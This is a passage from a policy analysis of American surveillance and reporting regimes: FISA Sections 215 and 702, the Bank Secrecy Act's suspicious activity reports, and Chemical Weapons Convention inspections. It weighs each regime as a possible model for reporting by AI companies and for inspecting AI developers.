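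The phone-record programme failed mostly because it duplicated other sources. Once the FBI had a suspicious number, it could ask the phone company for that number's records, and it had generally already done so. The programme required suspicion before a search, and analysts were not overwhelmed by false alarms.

In 2015 Congress ended the bulk programme with the USA Freedom Act. The companies kept the records, and the government needed the FISA court's approval to obtain those connected with a particular number, up to two steps away. The Act also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. But two steps still reached a very large number of people. In 2017 the NSA received 534 million call records under orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted three years of records because the companies had sent some that it had no right to hold, and in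 early 2019 it stopped collecting. The Board later found that the narrower programme had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. Section 215 expired in March 2020. That September a federal appeals court ruled in Moalin's case that the original bulk collection had been illegal, though it upheld his conviction.

### How Section 702 works

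The 1978 law largely did not cover surveillance of foreigners outside the United States. By 2008, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2023), many terrorists and other targets abroad were using American internet services. The government could need an individual court order to collect a foreigner's email from a company in California, just as it would for a spy in Washington. Congress therefore added Section 702.

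Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA court a certification that sets out the rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. The court decides whether the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, but agency analysts choose individual targets without its approval. They may pick any non-American they reasonably believe is abroad and likely to provide foreign intelligence, even someone not suspected of a crime. The government then gives an American company the target's email address or phone number and orders it to hand over the target's communications.

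Surveillance of a target also picks up the target's messages to and from Americans, which officials call incidental collection. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* stresses that this happens only when a target communicates with or about an American. But the intelligence agencies counted 89,138 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025, the latter figure according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview by the website anoni.net. The agencies store the messages, and analysts can later search them for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The FBI receives only the small share that comes from targets connected with its own full investigations.

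A 2024 law widened the range of companies that must assist with Section 702 surveillance. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center and a leading critic of the programme, called the range "dizzying". It probably includes AI companies that store foreign users' chats, though the government has not said publicly whether it has ever demanded them.

### Why targeted collection did better

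The Oversight Board's second report, published in July 2014, covered Section 702 and was much more favourable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on the programme. The Board reviewed several dozen terrorism cases and found that in about 30 of them the government had first learned of an operative or plot through Section 702. About 15 of the cases it reviewed had some connection to the United States, and the rest were entirely foreign.

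The best-known case is that of Najibullah Zazi. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to it for advice on making explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway, and arrested him. The surveillance exposed a plotter in the United States whom the government had not known about, and it gave the FBI information it could not simply have requested from a phone company.

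Targeting also largely avoids the base-rate problem of filtering an entire population for plotters. Very few people write to an al-Qaeda courier, and a good share of those who do are worth investigating.

Section 702 gave analysts the text of messages, while Section 215 gave them only numbers and times, so some of the difference between the programmes' results must have come from the text rather than from targeting. The evidence for bulk collection is better in Britain, where David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined about 60 cases in 2016. He concluded that the agencies had proved an operational need for bulk interception, which collects the contents of messages as well as data about them. Just under half of the intelligence reports of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, relied on it. The British cases suggest that bulk collection can work, but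 the American phone records show that a programme can run for years, with judges renewing it every 90 days, and make almost no difference to the threat it was set up to counter.

Targeted collection under Section 702 would be unlikely to find a man who plans an attack alone with the help of a chatbot, because he contacts no known terrorist. Zazi, by contrast, attracted attention because he wrote to someone the NSA was already watching.

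### Searching for Americans

The Board thought the core of Section 702 was lawful but wrote that parts of the programme, including the searches for Americans' messages, came "close to the line of constitutional reasonableness". Those searches have caused most of the trouble since. In October 2018 the FISA court held that the FBI's procedures violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, according to Just Security's *The FISA Court's 702 Opinions, Part I*. In April 2022 the court issued another critical opinion, the source of the most quoted number in the debate, 278,000.

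Sources disagree about what the figure of 278,000 counts. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, gives it as the number of searches the FBI ran in a single year and links it to a March 2026 ruling. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* quotes the 2022 opinion, which refers to more than 278,000 "non-compliant" searches. The government found these in its own review, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The figure therefore counts only improper searches. In total, the FBI ran up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021.

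The figure of 278,000 improper searches covers information collected under FISA generally, and The Record's *FBI misused controversial surveillance tool to investigate Jan. 6 protesters* dates the searches to 2020 and early 2021, which is more than one year. It does not mean that agents decided to break the rules 278,000 times. The FBI counts each name or address as one search, and agents could run thousands at once in a "batch". According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, a single mistake in a batch could produce a large number of violations. This way of counting also inflates the total of 3.4 million searches. About 1.9 million of them came from a few batches concerning foreign hackers who had attacked American infrastructure, and Justice Department reviewers found those proper, according to *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), from the law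 firm Wiley.

Some of the improper searches resembled what the Church Committee had found. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) reports that an analyst searched for the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the ground that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Government lawyers later found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to justify the search. Agents also searched for 133 people whom police had arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder. The court complained of a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries" (quoted in EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702*, 2023) but approved the FBI's revised rules. The opinion became public 13 months after the judge signed it.

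A change to the FBI's software seems to have helped most. Agents had often searched Section 702 data without meaning to, because the system included it by default. From 2021 they had to select it deliberately, and a lawyer had to approve large batches of searches. By the FBI's revised count, searches for Americans fell to 119,383 in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024. They rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, which the government called a slight increase. Congress wrote the internal approvals into law in 2024, after an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212-212 tie.

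The argument for requiring a warrant has succeeded once in court. In 2011 the FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a US permanent resident, as he tried to fly to Turkey on his way to Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. Prosecutors revealed only after his sentencing that some evidence came from Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), an appeals court held that collecting his emails with foreign targets was lawful. It considered searches of the stored messages separately, and said that searching such a large collection for an American began to look "more like a general warrant". In February 2025 the trial court became the first to rule that such searches normally need a warrant. The agents had searched over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a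 warrant would have frustrated them. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had followed the rules of the time. The case was on appeal again in March 2026.

The FISA court takes the opposite view, that looking through messages the government already holds lawfully is not a new search. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this practice to the FBI obtaining a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority in a fraud case. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because for crimes other than tax offences, federal law generally requires a judge's order before investigators can see the returns a taxpayer filed.

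A more practical objection is that officials often search for an American to find out whether there is a threat at all, when they have no probable cause to show a judge. This is a real drawback, but it is easy to overstate. The NSA found Zazi's email by reading a foreigner's mail, which no proposed warrant rule would prevent. At 7,413 searches a year, judges would face about 20 applications a day, and an exception for emergencies could cover the urgent ones. The searches most likely to disappear are those for which the FBI has only a hunch. It is hard to know how many of those ever stopped anything, because the government has published few examples.

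### The lapse of 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, so Congress has to reconsider it every few years, and in 2026 it could not agree. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to renew it for three years, with closer reviews of FBI searches but no warrant requirement, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The Senate declined to take up the bill. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) records that 19 Republicans voted against it, including Thomas Massie, who objected to the warrantless searches. Only seven Democrats voted in favour. Even Democrats who had long supported the programme opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the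 House Intelligence Committee, said that giving Pulte the power to search for Americans was like handing a machine gun to a five-year-old. Himes had defended the programme's internal safeguards for years, but evidently did not trust them to restrain an official he considered unfit.

The law lapsed at midnight on 12 June, but collection continued. When Congress passed Section 702, it allowed existing court orders to run until they expired, and the FISA court had approved the programme for another year on 17 March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Himes doubted that this arrangement would survive a legal challenge, and other members feared that companies would refuse to cooperate without legal protection. The Congressional Research Service answers much of this concern by pointing out that the companies' protection from lawsuits also continues,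 and that in 2008 the FISA court enforced an order under an earlier surveillance law that had already expired. Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified in the autumn that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone, which cites The Intercept.

A real cutoff would come in March, when the government would generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for every target whose messages it wanted from an American company. At the 2025 number of targets, that would mean more than 950 applications a day, so the government would probably drop most of the targets.

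In the 17 March order that lets the programme continue, the court also criticised it, but the government has not published the order. Macon notes that the government missed a legal deadline of 13 September to publish it. The only public accounts come from senators and the press. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the court objected to filters that let analysts narrow a broad search down to particular people, including Americans, without recording it as a search for an American. If that is right, the official count of 7,413 is too low by an unknown amount. FBI Director Kash Patel's claim that more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules would also be weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, since auditors can check only the searches that analysts record. AI tools that sort and summarise collected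 messages could make this gap in the records much larger.

Supporters want Section 702 renewed before January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both houses. They plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which members rarely vote down. Himes told *The Hill* that if Congress waited, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Civil liberties groups object to the plan. Guariglia (2026) argues in *EFF to Congress* that surveillance on this scale is too important for a must-pass bill, where members would get no separate vote on a warrant requirement. Officials warn that delay would put lives at risk, although the existing orders leave Congress about ten weeks of the new year to act.

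On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a combined bill that would fund the government past 11 December and might include the defence bill. Thune hoped to release a text that weekend, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). Nobody outside the negotiations yet knew whether the bill would include Section 702.

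### What surveillance does to people it never targets

Surveillance may also lead people to avoid lawful reading or conversation because someone might be watching, even if no analyst ever looks at them. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 created a natural experiment, because millions of people learned of the surveillance at once while the surveillance itself stayed the same.

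Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied how Wikipedia traffic changed after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. His 2016 study tracked monthly views over 32 months for 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", drawn from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security monitors. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then fell by about 20% and kept declining, while articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable break. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches in the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get them into trouble with the American government, though the fall was only a few per cent. The timing is persuasive in both studies, but interest in terrorism also changes with the news, and studying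 a single event cannot rule out every other explanation.

Surveys have produced larger numbers, but they are weaker evidence. In October 2013, PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, questioned 520 American writers and found that 28% had cut back on or avoided social media and 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. The writers who replied may have been the most worried. In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring them before asking whether they would comment on a post about American air strikes. The reminder made some participants less willing to voice an opinion they thought unpopular, especially those who considered the surveillance justified. However, Sören Preibusch found in 2015 that public interest in privacy tools rose after the disclosures and soon faded.

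Based on these studies, a modest chilling effect is likely, but its duration is uncertain. The studies do not cover chatbots, where people reveal much more than they do in encyclopedia searches.

### The European court's safeguards

Snowden's documents also revealed that British agencies were tapping undersea cables that carry internet traffic. Campaign groups and journalists challenged the practice in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021. They did not have to prove that anyone had read their messages. The US Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702 in 2013 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages.

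The European judges held that a state may intercept communications in bulk without suspecting the people involved. They reasoned that the interference with privacy grows at each stage, as the agency gathers the data, filters it by search terms, has an analyst read it, and keeps and shares it. The court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". An authority independent of the government must approve the interception at the outset, the agency must justify each later step as necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the process and review it afterwards. The law must also state the permitted grounds for interception, how agencies select and examine material, and when they may share it and must destroy it.

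Britain's old system failed on three points. A government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not say what kinds of search terms the agencies would use, and no senior official had to authorise a term linked to a particular person in advance. Parliament had already replaced the system in 2016 with one in which a judge must also approve each warrant.

The court required less for searches for a named person than American reformers want. It accepted approval inside the agency if officials recorded their reasons and outsiders could check them, and the FBI's rules since 2024 come fairly close to that. But an American warrant rule would protect only Americans and permanent residents. Under any of the bills before Congress, the FBI could still search for other foreigners' messages without asking a judge. The European safeguards do not depend on nationality, and in *Wieder and Guarnieri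 v. United Kingdom* (2023) the court extended them to people living abroad whose messages British agencies had intercepted in Britain.

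## The Bank Secrecy Act and the duty to report customers

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the longest-running American system in which private companies watch their customers for the state, and several proposals for regulating AI are modeled on it. Banks have to find the suspects themselves, whereas under Section 702 the government names a target and a company hands over that target's messages.

### What a bank must do

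A bank must first find out who its customer is. In December 1998, federal regulators proposed a rule called "Know Your Customer". It would have required banks to determine where each customer's money came from and which transactions were normal for that person. One regulator received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and the regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required identity checks in the Patriot Act. Banks now collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from anyone opening an account. When the customer is a company, they must also identify each person who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). Banks must also understand each customer well enough to notice unusual transactions, which is much of what the 1998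 proposal would have required.

A bank must also report any customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. It files this currency transaction report whether or not anything looks wrong. Splitting up deposits to stay below the threshold, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money was earned legally. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that the Treasury set the $10,000 figure in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023.

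Filing a suspicious activity report requires judgement. A bank must file one on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is connected with a crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than probable cause. The bank normally has 30 days to send the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database 464 government agencies can search directly without a warrant.

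A 1992 law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report and protects the bank from lawsuits for filing it. Appeals courts disagree about whether this immunity covers a bank that reports someone in bad faith. In practice, most customers could not bring such a case, because they never learn of the report.

### How the courts accepted it

Bankers and customers challenged the Act almost immediately. They argued that a bank keeping records on the Treasury's orders was acting as a government agent and so "seizing" its customers' papers. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping and reporting rules, six to three. The Court did not fully settle the customers' objection to domestic cash reports, since none of those suing had claimed to make cash transactions large enough to report. Justice Powell voted with the majority but warned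 that extending the reporting rules significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions.

Two years later Powell wrote the opinion in *United States v. Miller*. A warehouse fire in Georgia had exposed an illegal distillery, and federal agents subpoenaed the tenant's records from two banks, which did not tell him. The Court held, with two dissents, that a depositor has no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of his account, even though the Act had required the bank to keep them. After the two decisions, the government could make banks create records about their customers, and the customers had no constitutional right to object when it sought those records. *Miller* became one of the foundations of the third-party doctrine.

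Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The Act generally requires a federal agency that wants a person's bank records to use a subpoena or similar demand, tell the customer, and allow time to object in court. But it does not bind state or local police, and it exempts the reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. A customer may therefore be able to contest a federal request for one bank statement but not a secret report describing months of transactions.

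### What investigators get from the reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Officials searched the database more than 63.9 million times.

Most of the cash reports go unread. Officials used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023. GAO explains that this figure could be too high or too low, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them, or read a summary on screen without leaving a record. Some agencies also use their own copies of the data, but even including those, officials opened less than 3% of the ten years of reports during 2023.

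Nobody publishes a comparable figure for suspicious activity reports. The best substitute is *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 2017 data by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby. The banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. Among those that kept track, the median bank heard back from investigators on about 4% of its reports. Very roughly, one alert in 600 led investigators to contact the bank. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so this figure understates the reports' value, but it illustrates the base-rate problem in a working system.

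The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives the clearest account of how reports help. *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (IRS, 2026) shows that 88.6% of the criminal investigations the agency opened that year concerned someone who already appeared in a filing, but only 11.7% began with a filing. Nearly nine in ten of the investigations that began with a filing began with a suspicious activity report. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), by the critic Anthony, concludes from the same data that the system produced only about 275 IRS cases. That figure leaves out cases that began with other kinds of filing. Including them gives about 308, based on his own estimate of total investigations. The figure also covers only one agency. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank filings in 2025, though FinCEN does not say how many of them the bureau would have caught without the filings.

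Anthony, who works for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that if reports mostly help after investigators have a suspect, the police should get a warrant for that person's records. Defenders' best reply is that police need to know which bank to ask before they can use a warrant, and agencies told GAO that account information was what they valued most in cash reports. But Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act already provides a more targeted way to find accounts. Investigators send FinCEN the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and banks check their own files. In 2025 investigators submitted the names of 6,883 people and organisations and got 64,259 matches, about nine each. Two-thirds of the agencies GAO surveyed could have used this method instead of cash reports, although only a quarter thought it would work about as well.

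Defenders also point out that the rules make criminals behave oddly. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House, was making cash withdrawals of $50,000 until bank staff questioned him in 2012. He then switched to amounts below $10,000. The FBI and the IRS investigated the pattern and found that he was paying a man to stay silent about being sexually abused by Hastert as a boy. It was too late to prosecute the abuse, but Hastert went to prison for structuring. Banks report suspected structuring more than 900,000 times a year.

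The reports can also reveal networks that no single bank could see. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* describes an analysis of suspected Iranian money flows in 2024, and ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues analysis of fentanyl-related BSA reports* (2025) describes another that found $1.4 billion in suspected fentanyl transactions. Both totals are sums that banks thought suspicious and don't measure how much crime anyone stopped.

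Bank reporting has a weaker record of preventing mass violence. The 9/11 Commission staff found that no bank had filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks. The staff did not blame the banks, because the transactions looked ordinary. Money laundering usually involves large or repeated payments, but an attack can require little money.

### Why banks report too much

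In October 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, after the bank had left most of its transactions out of its automatic monitoring for years. Banks face no comparable penalty for filing a needless report. If, to use invented figures, a report costs $1,000 in staff time and a missed one would cost $1 million in fines and lawyers' fees, the bank saves money by filing whenever it thinks the chance of being punished for not filing is above one in a thousand, even if it is almost sure the customer is innocent. Banks do face this kind of incentive, and the immunity and secrecy rules strengthen it by removing the customer's power to complain.

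When William J. Fox was FinCEN's director, he used the term "defensive filing" for reports on activity that is not really suspicious (*Remarks of William J. Fox*). Two decades later, John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for the reporting system, said it often overwhelmed investigators with reports that were not useful, according to Orrick's *Treasury's Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025).

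The economist Előd Takáts (2011) showed in a formal model that larger fines can leave the state with less information, because they push banks to report weaker suspicions until the serious ones are hard to find. He suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A fee would make banks choose more carefully what to report, but it would also tempt them to overlook real crimes, so the right amount would be hard to set.

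Complying with the act is expensive, but estimates of the cost vary widely. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) put the direct cost to 11 banks in 2018 at between $14,000 and $21 million each. The cost was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, FinCEN assumes that a report takes 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute's members say it takes 21.41. Only 15 large banks answered the institute's survey, and they have a reason to exaggerate. The estimate of $59 billion a year that critics often quote comes from a company that sells compliance software.

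### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank that finds a customer too risky or too expensive to monitor can close the account. This makes financial sense even when the customer is probably honest, because a small account may earn less than one investigation costs. In February 2015, a California bank closed the accounts of the firms that Somalis in the United States used to send money home. The bank had handled most of that money. Charities working in war zones have had similar trouble. Since the bank cannot reveal a suspicious activity report, the customer often gets no explanation and has nothing specific to rebut.

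Some lawful customers have also had their money seized. In 2013 the IRS took almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, because she habitually deposited less than $10,000 at a time. Prosecutors never charged her, and the government eventually returned the money. In 2019 Congress barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

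### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to reduce low-value reporting without repealing the duty. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that a transaction close to $10,000 is not suspicious for that reason alone, as Orrick summarises. They also said banks need not automatically review a customer again after filing a report, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. The guidance clarified existing law, so any drop in reporting will depend on whether bank examiners follow it.

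FinCEN proposed a rule in April 2026 that would judge a bank mainly on whether its compliance programme works as a whole. The proposal accepts that no bank can catch every illicit payment, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). That could weaken the motive for defensive filing, but Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes that the proposal would not change the reporting rules. Bankers want the threshold for reporting cash transactions raised to at least $30,000. Even a $20,000 threshold could deprive the IRS of useful reports. According to the agency's published figures, the main subject had a cash report below that amount in 46% of the investigations it opened in 2025, though it does not say how many of those cases depended on such a report.

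In October 2026, FinCEN also dropped proposals to extend its rules to private cryptocurrency wallets and to "mixers", services that obscure where cryptocurrency came from (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*).

The government is also finding new uses for the customer checks. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to state explicitly that banks may ask about the immigration status of a business customer's owners. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) stresses that the proposal would not require banks to ask, but WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that future governments may examine whether banks passed the answers on for immigration enforcement. *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans' bank accounts*,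 from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, reports that members of Congress have alleged that FinCEN and the FBI sent banks lists of characteristics and encouraged them to report matching customers. If that is true, officials were using banks to run searches without an individual suspect.

### What would carry over to AI services

An AI company could adopt much of this system quickly. It can check who its customers are, keep records, and send reports to a central office, and Congress could give it the same immunity that banks have. It would probably also face the same incentives as banks. If a company faced a large fine for missing one attacker but no penalty for reporting a thousand novelists and toxicologists, it would report them and might close their accounts too. A law could counter this by penalising careless reports. It could also require that companies be told which reports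 proved useful, and that the people reported eventually be notified.

The cash threshold has no counterpart in a conversation. Ten thousand dollars is a crude line, but banks can apply it mechanically and examiners can check that they did. The length of a chat says nothing about its danger, since one short question about a pathogen may matter more than a thousand pages of fiction about murder. An AI reporting law would therefore have to rely on suspicion, which is where the over-reporting happens. (Computing power can be measured, which is why proposals for customer checks at cloud companies look more like the banking rules.)

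Structuring is also harder to detect in conversations. A bank can add up five cash deposits, but if an attacker splits a dangerous project into questions a chemistry student might ask, only someone who understands the project can see that they are related. People who split up cash also usually need a bank eventually, whereas someone can run a downloaded model without going through an AI company.

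The legal basis is also less secure. *Miller* rested partly on the view that cheques are "not confidential communications but negotiable instruments", which people use to do business. A conversation about someone's illness or marriage is much closer to a confidential communication, and a report on it would have to include some of the text so that an investigator could judge it. Powell's 1974 warning about extending the reporting rules would apply more strongly here.

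Speed may matter most if the aim is prevention. A report filed within 30 days can help convict a launderer who has been moving money for years, and investigators may find it useful long afterwards. But someone planning an attack could carry it out before anyone read the report.

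## Chemical weapons inspections and the inspection of AI developers

The Bank Secrecy Act makes companies watch their customers. A state can instead inspect the companies that make a dangerous product, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have done since 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are also used in ordinary goods such as pesticides and inks, so enforcing it means inspecting private factories. The United States had to decide how to let international inspectors into American plants without breaching the Fourth Amendment. Its compromise is a plausible model for inspecting AI developers.

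### Routine and challenge inspections

Each member country declares the plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, checks these declarations through routine inspections, which don't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. Inspectors examine Schedule 1 chemicals most closely. These include nerve agents such as sarin and have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 plants for inspection at random, with some weight given to geography and to what it knows about each site.

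A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another member of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, whether or not the site has been declared. The treaty's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows the accused government to be given as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The government can then dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. An offender could therefore have about five days to hide evidence, which is why the inspectors may film and log the vehicles that leave.

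The host can protect its secrets through what the treaty calls managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. If it keeps something from the inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show them in another way that the thing is not being used to break the treaty. The inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

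### The Fourth Amendment dispute

Routine inspections resembled the safety inspections that American courts already allowed. Challenge inspections were harder to defend, because inspectors could inspect any building in the country on a foreign government's accusation.

Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute told a Senate subcommittee that the treaty was unconstitutional. He called the idea that the state may search closely regulated industries without a warrant "pernicious to the core", because it removes the independent judge who decides whether the facts justify a search. He also endorsed an argument by the law professor John Yoo that foreign officials cannot exercise federal power over Americans, since American voters have no way to hold them to account. Pilon did not think requiring warrants would solve the treaty's problems, because other countries could then require them too, and the inspections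 would no longer catch violators.

The Clinton administration explained how chemical weapons inspections could comply with the Fourth Amendment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996). It expected most owners to consent, partly because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If an owner refused, the government would get an administrative warrant, as a building inspector does. The department thought this kind of warrant would also be enough for challenge inspections of declared plants, but accepted that an undeclared site might require a criminal warrant based on probable cause. If the government lacked the evidence for one, the inspection would not go ahead. The department argued that the United States would still be complying with the treaty, which lets a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches.

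In April 1997, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The last condition in the U.S. Senate's resolution (1997) requires a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection that an owner refuses, even at a declared plant. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* credits this condition to Republican senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms, though Heritage continued to oppose the treaty.

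Congress turned the compromise into law in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The procedure, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, starts with a request for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government goes to a judge with a sworn statement that the plant must file declarations, that the OPCW chose it by the agreed method, and that the inspection will cover specified areas and documents between specified dates. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the statement is complete. For a challenge inspection, the government needs evidence that someone is breaking the law. Wilfully obstructing a properly authorised inspection is illegal.

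The Act also limits how much inspectors can do:

- A judge may not approve a routine visit to a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant that has already had two that year. The whole country need not accept more than 20 a year at Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted organic chemicals.
- Inspectors may not see financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it.
- No sample may leave the United States for analysis.
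- The President may refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security.

The President's veto has little to do with the Fourth Amendment. It also seems to go further than the treaty allows, since managed access lets a government shield sensitive things during a visit but still requires it to provide access. Any other government could claim the same exception, which is close to what Pilon predicted.

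### What the inspections achieved

The routine inspections have worked without a constitutional crisis. American industrial sites had undergone 100 of them by January 2009, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Challenge inspections have never been used. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no member has requested one since 1997. American judges have therefore never had to decide what evidence would justify a warrant for one.

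Challenge inspections have gone unused even though not every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention obeyed it. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its government had used sarin in 2017. Members sent the OPCW there under improvised arrangements instead. A government considering a challenge inspection probably worries that it will find nothing and that its rival will demand one in return. AI inspections that depended on a formal accusation might also go unused, so an AI law would have to rely mainly on regular visits.

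Inspections also could not detect small groups working in secret. In its resolution, the Senate found that the treaty would not have prevented Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult made its sarin at its own compound, which nobody would have declared. Inspections of the largest AI developers would miss such groups too.

### A warrant to inspect an AI developer

The chemical weapons law requires a warrant whenever the owner refuses an inspection. An AI inspection law with the same requirement would not depend on the Supreme Court adding AI to the short list of closely regulated industries it discussed in *Patel*, the hotel register case.

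*Barlow's* shows how easily an inspector could get a warrant. Bill Barlow, who ran an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, turned away a federal safety inspector who didn't have one. The Court sided with Barlow, but said the inspector could have obtained a warrant on the same weaker grounds as in *Camara*, by showing that the inspection followed a general plan based on neutral criteria. Congress could already authorize inspections of AI developers under such warrants, whether or not AI counts as a closely regulated industry.

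If Congress wanted inspectors to enter without a warrant, it would have to meet the conditions in *Burger*. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, surprise visits must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must tell owners what to expect and limit when, where and what inspectors may search. A careful statute might meet these conditions, but there would be a good chance of losing in court, and the gain would be small because a judge can issue a warrant without warning the company. Companies might also resist because inspections can lead to prosecution. In *Burger*, police officers inspecting a Brooklyn junkyard found stolen vehicles, and the state used the discovery to prosecute the owner.

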